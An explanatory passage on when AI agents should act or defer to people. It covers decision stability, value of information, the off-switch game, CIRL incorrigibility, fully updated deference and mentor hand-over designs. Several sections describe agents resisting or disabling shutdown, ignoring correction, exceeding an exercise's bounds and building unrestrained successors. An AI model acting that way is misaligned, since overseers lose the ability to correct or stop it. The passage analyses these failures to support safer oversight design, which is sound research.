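| Patients | Internal model | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | either | 40% | 60% |
| Taking the second drug | first | 20% | 80% |
| Taking the second drug | second | 80% | 40% |

An observer who had seen the AI prefer treatment B for every usual patient could not tell which treatment it would choose for the new patients. By Bellot and colleagues' formula, the AI might believe that B is up to 80 percentage points better for them, or up to 40 points worse.

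Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when observers can rule out an action in a new situation. Ruling one out is easier when the situation was common in the data they already have, and observing the agent in more environments narrows the possibilities further. If the agent learns only that something has changed, observers who don't know how it interprets the change cannot rule out any action. All these results assume that the agent understands its original environment and maximises expected value according to its model. An agent that did neither could be even harder to predict.

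In the directory example, an agent that calculates expected values and an agent that deletes everything behave identically for every $p$ from 0 to 0.04. They behave differently only when $p$ is above 0.05. But an agent that still deletes above 0.05 may have read the new figure without believing it. In that case, its model never changed. The checker could ask the agent to estimate $p$ after it reads the altered report, although the agent might not act on the estimate it states. In Anthropic's reruns, for example, Mythos 5 usually noted the stronger signs of a real target but went outside the exercise just as often.

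### A paired test

A better test uses both perturbations that should change the decision and perturbations that shouldn't, and scores the two kinds separately. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used this design on language models that judge whether an agent has followed a written safety policy. They first reworded the policy without changing its meaning, for instance replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from", and had three people confirm that the versions were equivalent. They then replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. A judge that ignored the policy would pass the first part and fail the second.

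Switching to the lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts of the four main judges, almost always from unsafe to safe, as it should. Rewording the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, after Weng and colleagues subtracted the rate at which a judge contradicted itself on an identical prompt. These numbers hardly support their description of the two responses as comparable in strength, but a judge that changes one verdict in eleven because of wording is still unreliable.

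For an agent that has decided to delete a directory at $p = 0.02$, a small paired test might look like this:

| New information | Best action | Always deletes | Asks after any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ is 0.01 | delete | correct | wrong |
| $p$ is 0.04 | delete | correct | wrong |
| A log entry has a different timestamp | delete | correct | wrong |
| $p$ is 0.10 | archive | wrong | wrong |
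| $p$ is 0.30 | ask | wrong | correct |
| A nightly backup needs the directory in place | ask | wrong | correct |

The agent that always deletes scores 100% on cases where the choice should stay the same and 0% on cases where it should change. The agent that asks after any change scores 0% and 67%, respectively. Only an agent that responds to the relevant information scores 100% on both. A combined score would hide this difference, because if 90 out of 100 cases called for no change, the agent that always deletes would score 90%.

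Pochampally tested an ordinary benchmark in a similar way, using a simple keyword rule to decide whether to act or ask. The rule agreed with the annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten language models achieved. It gave the same answer to 15 of 16 paraphrases and, because it is fixed, always gives the same answer to the same text. But the benchmark also contains 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one important feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the bin or deletes it permanently. The rule's decision changed in only 9 of these pairs. The language models' rate of acting changed in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of them.

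Changing a feature does not always change the right answer, however. The annotators' support for acting fell in only 20 of the 48 pairs. A later review found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also differed in some other way. Designers of paired tests should therefore change only one thing at a time and establish the right choice for both versions before running the agent.

The two kinds of change should also alter similar amounts of text, so that an agent cannot pass just by reacting to how much is new. For example, a new timestamp and a new backup job can each alter one line of what the agent reads. Some mistakes also lose much more expected value than others. Deleting instead of archiving at $p = 0.06$ loses only 0.8, while deleting instead of asking at $p = 0.30$ loses 22. Reporting the average loss next to the two scores would distinguish agents that get close calls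 wrong from agents that miss obvious dangers.

The result also depends on the standard used to judge which choice is right. The table uses the agent's own objective, so an agent whose penalty for losing needed files was ten times too low could still get a perfect score. A designer could instead use the owner's 1% safety limit. Deleting would then be wrong at $p = 0.04$, and an agent that kept its original choice there would fail.

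## Should an agent act without asking when its decision is stable?

An agent that uses its world model properly may still find that one action is best in every model it considers. By its own calculation, it then has nothing to gain from asking anyone.

To see why, give each model $m$ in the perturbation set a probability $w_m$. The *value of information* is what the agent can expect if it chooses after learning which model is true, minus what it can expect if it chooses now:

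$$\sum_m w_m \max_a V_m(a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_m w_m V_m(a).$$

If the same action $a^*$ is best in every model, both terms equal $\sum_m w_m V_m(a^*)$ and their difference is zero. Asking is then the worse choice if it has any downside, even a minute's delay.

In the directory example, suppose $p$ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.10. An agent that learned $p$ would delete at 0 and archive at 0.10, for an average value of 7. Without knowing $p$, its best expected value is 5, so learning $p$ is worth 2. If $p$ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.04, the agent deletes either way, so learning $p$ is worth nothing.

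The zero value applies only to questions whose possible answers are separate models in the set. Suppose $p = 0.02$ and the agent has a free register of who uses which files. It would delete in 98% of cases, for a value of 10, and ask in the rest, for a value of 2. The average is 9.84, compared with 8 for deleting straight away, so the register is worth 1.84, although learning the exact value of $p$ was worth nothing.

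The agent's whole plan also has to be the same in every model. At the junction with two doors, the models shared only the best first step, and learning the correct door in advance would raise the agent's expected value from 2 to 10.

### The chance that the decision would stay the same

A decision that could change may still be unlikely to. The *same-decision probability*, which Darwiche and Choi introduced in 2010, measures how likely it is to stay the same. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, define it as the probability that the agent would make the same decision after further observations. If $e$ is the evidence so far, $h$ a possible result of those observations and $d$ the resulting decision, then

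$$\text{SDP} = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid e)\,\big[\,d(e,h) = d(e)\,\big],$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if the two decisions match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose the agent estimates $p$ at 0.02 and could read an access log before it deletes the directory. It believes the log shows recent access for 80% of directories that someone needs and for 10% of the others.

| Log shows | Probability | $p$ after reading | Best action |
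|---|---|---|---|
| No recent access | 88.6% | 0.5% | delete |
| Recent access | 11.4% | 14% | archive |

The same-decision probability is 88.6%. Reading the log would raise the agent's expected value from 8 to 8.82, so the agent should read it if the downside of reading it is less than 0.82.

Now suppose the agent wrongly estimates $p$ at 0.001. Even if the log showed recent access, the agent would raise its estimate only to 0.8% and would still delete. The same-decision probability is now 100%, so the agent sees no value in checking the log. The error makes the decision look more secure, but it also makes deleting dangerous. If someone actually needs 30% of these directories, the agent will delete needed files 30% of the time without opening the log.

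A high same-decision probability can also mean that the remaining observations are too weak to change the decision. Chen and colleagues describe a system that reports an intrusion when its probability is at least 50%. After readings from two of its four sensors, the probability is 59.9%. The other two sensors are so unreliable that no reading from them could reverse the decision, so the same-decision probability is 100%, even though there is about a 40% chance that nobody has broken in.

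In another example from Chen and colleagues, a firm can invest 5 million dollars in a start-up or earn 500,000 dollars from a bank. It can first investigate the founders' idea and the competition. In one version, the same-decision probability is 60%. In another it is 99%, because only a rare combination of findings would justify investing, but investing would then be so profitable that the investigation is worth 680,000 dollars, the same as in the first version. Chen and colleagues suggest that a cautious firm might skip the investigation in the 99% version. In a safety test, caution favors investigating even at 99%, because the findings that would change the decision, though only 1% likely, could be the ones that reveal a catastrophe.

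The measure can help an agent choose what to ask. *Optimal Feature Selection for Decision Robustness in Bayesian Networks*, by Choi, Darwiche and Van den Broeck, gives the example of a conference chair who has time to read only one of three assessments of each paper. One reviewer's assessment is the most informative about a paper's quality, and reading it alone leads to the same decision as reading all three for 90% of papers. The area chair's summary is less informative but leads to the same decision for 92%. These figures are also computed from a model, so the agent can use them to compare the questions in that model but not to find questions the model leaves out.

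### The off-switch game

An agent can also ask whether a person wants it to go ahead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is $U$. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it proceed or switch it off.

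Acting at once is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$, so without the person's help the robot can expect at most $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$. A rational person allows the action only when $U$ is positive, which makes waiting worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. The gain from deferring is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0) \;\ge\; 0.$$

An agent that waits for a person's decision gains the value of the information in that decision. Suppose the action's utility $U$ is 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting without asking has an expected utility of $9 - 5 = 4$. Waiting has an expected utility of 9, because the person would block the action if it were harmful. The gain of 5 is the harm avoided, 50, times its probability, 0.1.

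If every value of $U$ that the robot considers possible is positive, acting is better than switching off in every case it considers. Its decision to act is then stable, and it calculates zero gain from deferring. It would calculate the same zero even if it were wrong to be certain that $U$ is positive.

The gain and the robot's tolerance for human error both shrink long before the gain reaches zero. The last column of the table gives the highest human error rate, in either direction, at which waiting for the person is still better than acting.

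| Robot's probability that $U = -50$ | Acting | Waiting | Gain | Tolerable human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| 1% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | none |

If asking lowers the robot's payoff by 1, the robot stops asking once it estimates the probability of harm at below 2%. If the true probability is still 10%, each decision not to ask loses 4 on average compared with asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also includes a penalty for deferring in its model. An agent without uncertainty never gains from deferring in that model, so any penalty is enough to make it act.

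### Overseers who make mistakes

Deferring to a human is not always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Putting a large red off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible, because the car can determine what it should do and the toddler can't.

For a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain from deferring is

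$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] \;-\; |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot\pi$ is the rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as $U$ rises, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the gain from deferring to someone whose approval tracks $U$. The second is the loss the robot would expect if interruptions were random. As the robot becomes certain, $\sigma^2$ approaches zero and only the expected loss remains. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

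Overseers can also err because they know less than the agent about the consequences. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the example of a software agent that has read a codebase and knows of possible failures that its supervisor cannot see. In the directory example, the owner might approve the deletion without knowing that a nightly backup depends on the directory. An agent that has found the backup should mention it when asking for approval, because the owner's approval would otherwise not be evidence that they accept the risk to the backup.

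*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three assumptions behind the result: that the game happens once, that the person is rational, and that feedback is free. Minor changes to these assumptions can produce agents that resist correction. The post also suggests that a weaker form of deference may still protect against the worst outcomes. The arithmetic above partly supports this. If asking lowers the payoff by 1, a robot facing a possible loss of 5,000 instead of 50 asks until it puts the probability of harm below 0.02%, provided it considers the loss possible.

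### When the true objective is missing

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when an agent's beliefs leave out the true objective. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent tries to maximise a person's reward while learning what that reward is from the person's behaviour.

In Carey's example, an agent chooses between a risky action, worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the person, and a safe one worth 1. The person knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and the agent considers the two equally likely. If $\theta$ is 1, the risky action is worth $-50$. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake reverses a sign, so the agent calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead.

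The faulty agent values the risky action at 2 or 54, and the safe one at 1. It prefers the risky action for both values of $\theta$, so its decision is stable across everything it is uncertain about. If the person orders the safe action, the agent can only conclude that the person made a mistake, because the safe action is never best by the agent's own formula. In 5% of cases, the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1, which reduces the game's expected value by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever orders the person gives.

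A shutdown button doesn't help if the agent decides for itself whether to obey it, because a faulty agent will make the same calculation and carry on. If the designers instead hard-code obedience to the button, the person can order the safe action and press the button if the agent disobeys. This gives 1 when the agent works and 0 when it is faulty, for an expected value of 0.9.

The hard-coded button fails again if the agent can take a route on which nobody can press it. Carey considers two remedies. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes even a working agent shut itself down. The second, giving the agent the reward it expected from continuing, works if avoiding the button would lower its total reward, but fails if doing so would raise it even slightly.

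One reply is to keep the agent's beliefs broad, so that it never becomes certain. In Carey's example, suppose the agent believes that people give the best order 99% of the time and otherwise choose at random. If it also gave just over a 0.5% probability to the sign being wrong, an order to take the safe action would persuade it to obey. But someone has to think of that possibility in advance. The faulty agent was already as uncertain as it could be about $\theta$, which didn't help because the error was elsewhere. Carey argues that reliable deference would require uncertainty about everything that could matter, which is computationally intractable.

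Testing a decision against a broader range of perturbations can also make an agent less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making a robot less certain than the evidence justified strengthened its incentive to defer but lowered the value it produced. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Carey would prefer obedience to depend on one small, verified component rather than on all of the agent's beliefs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. An agent built this way stops when told to, even if it calculates that the person has nothing to teach it.

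### Fully updated deference

Even an agent with suitable uncertainty may lose it by learning. If it defers because people know more about its goal, it has a reason to learn what they know, and once it has learned everything it can, it no longer has that reason to defer. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. They raised it as an objection to work by Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, including the off-switch game.

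The prospect of learning can make an agent resist shutdown straight away. Suppose it considers three goals equally likely. Pursuing the right one is worth 10 and pursuing a wrong one is worth 0, while people working without the agent would achieve 6. The agent compares three options:

- Picking a goal now is worth about 3.3.
- Letting people switch it off is worth 6.
- Staying on, studying people at a cost of 1 and then pursuing the right goal is worth 9.

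The agent would accept shutdown if it had only the first two options, but with the third available it prefers to stay on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, noting that a robot with other ways to learn about the goal may disable its switch, gather the information and then decide.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The AI would welcome questions about colour. But it would consider an objection to the paperclips themselves irrelevant, because making paperclips is best under every hypothesis it has.

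Defenders of Russell's approach reply that the agent in the paperclip case goes wrong because its beliefs exclude what people want, not because it learns. This is Carey's problem again. If the true goal is among the three and the agent interprets the evidence correctly, staying on is worth 9, and people who understood this would not want to stop it. The reply is sound, but people still need a shutdown that works. They usually can't check whether an agent's beliefs include their real goals, and an agent whose beliefs exclude those goals will be just as confident after learning.

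### Asking when several actions remain plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early attempt to base a robot's decision to ask for help on measured errors instead of the robot's own confidence. When someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, a language model lists up to four possible next steps. KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores every option. The robot keeps every option whose score exceeds a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

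Ren and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, as SafeCommit later did. They used 400 past situations in which they had labelled the correct step. With a target of 85%, the robot completes at least 85% of tasks if new situations resemble the old ones and the person answers correctly. For tasks with several steps, the system scores each past task by the lowest confidence it gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

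KnowNo's guarantee doesn't depend on the language model being well calibrated. GPT-3.5 had a strong bias towards the last two options on the list, but KnowNo still met its target by asking for help in 86% of kitchen tasks, compared with 67% for the researchers' main model. Across the experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods it was tested against.

Like SafeCommit's bound, the guarantee covers all cases together, so the robot may fail more often on the tasks it does alone than the overall rate suggests. When the correct option is missing, the person can halt the robot if several wrong options remain, but if only one remains, the robot carries it out unchecked. If the robot asked for help in 67% of tasks and failed in 15% overall, it could have failed in up to 45% of the tasks it did alone. Ren and colleagues also assume that the robot's list of nearby objects is correct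 and that it can carry out the step it chooses.

### Handing over when something is new

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted *mentor*, either a person or another program, when a situation is unfamiliar. The agent's true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its beliefs allow for rewards as low as $-L$, where the designers choose a large $L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes it has little more to gain and much to lose from anything new. The mentor chooses the action whenever the expected value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below.

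If the agent assigns probability $f$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its expected value is at most $1 - (L+1)f$. With $L = 999$, a probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger a hand-over.

The agent continues to treat disaster as possible because its beliefs include every environment that a computer program could generate, with more weight on shorter programs. Some of these environments match all its past experience but turn terrible the first time a particular event occurs. If a short program can recognise the event, the agent has to take such an environment seriously, because no past observation can rule it out.

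Ebtekar and Cohen prove three main results:

- *Safety.* If the shortest program that recognises an event is $K$ bits long and $L$ is at least $2^{K+C}$, where $C$ is a fixed constant, the agent's own planner never triggers that event before a mentor does.
- *Few safety hand-overs.* The expected number of steps at which the −1 rule applies is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $w$ is the agent's initial probability for the true environment.
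- *Performance.* The agent matches or outperforms its best mentor at all but a vanishing share of steps. The number of exceptions in the first $T$ steps grows little faster than $T^{2/3}$.

The first two results imply a trade-off between protecting against events that take more bits to describe and keeping the limit on hand-overs low. Each extra bit doubles the required $L$, which also doubles the limit. Twenty extra bits would raise both about a millionfold.

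This design follows a 2020 proposal by Cohen and Marcus Hutter. Their agent also consulted a mentor but was pessimistic in a different way, choosing among world models by how badly they predicted things would go. Ebtekar and Cohen say the newer agent is simpler and has a tighter safety bound. They also prove how quickly it catches up with its mentors, whereas the 2020 result guaranteed only that the earlier agent would catch up eventually.

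The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly. It avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones. The safety result also depends on the mentors, since it doesn't prevent a disaster that a mentor causes first. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### When to ask about a stable decision

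If an agent finds even one plausible model in which another action is better, it has shown that a question is worth considering. Instability is therefore a good reason to ask, unless the difference in value is too small to justify asking. Stability is a weaker reason not to ask, because the agent would have to check every model that matters, using the right objective, to show that nothing is worth asking.

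How strongly a stable decision supports acting without asking depends on what could go wrong outside the agent's models. In the earlier example of the nightly backup, a chance of just over 0.6% that deleting would cause a further loss of 1,000 was enough to make asking the better choice. If the extra loss were only 20, because someone could restore the files, the chance would have to exceed 30% for asking to be better. An agent should therefore ask more readily before irreversible actions, even when its decision is stable. The probability has to come from outside the agent's models, for example from how often similar agents have met problems they had not considered.

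A designer can collect that evidence by making the agent ask about a random sample of its stable decisions. Otherwise the agent would never discover its mistakes, like the KWIK learner whose hypotheses all agree. If it asks about one in 20, 6,000 stable decisions provide 300 checks. If the overseers can recognise harm and find none in those 300, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the agent's stable decisions are harmful, as long as the agent keeps meeting similar situations.
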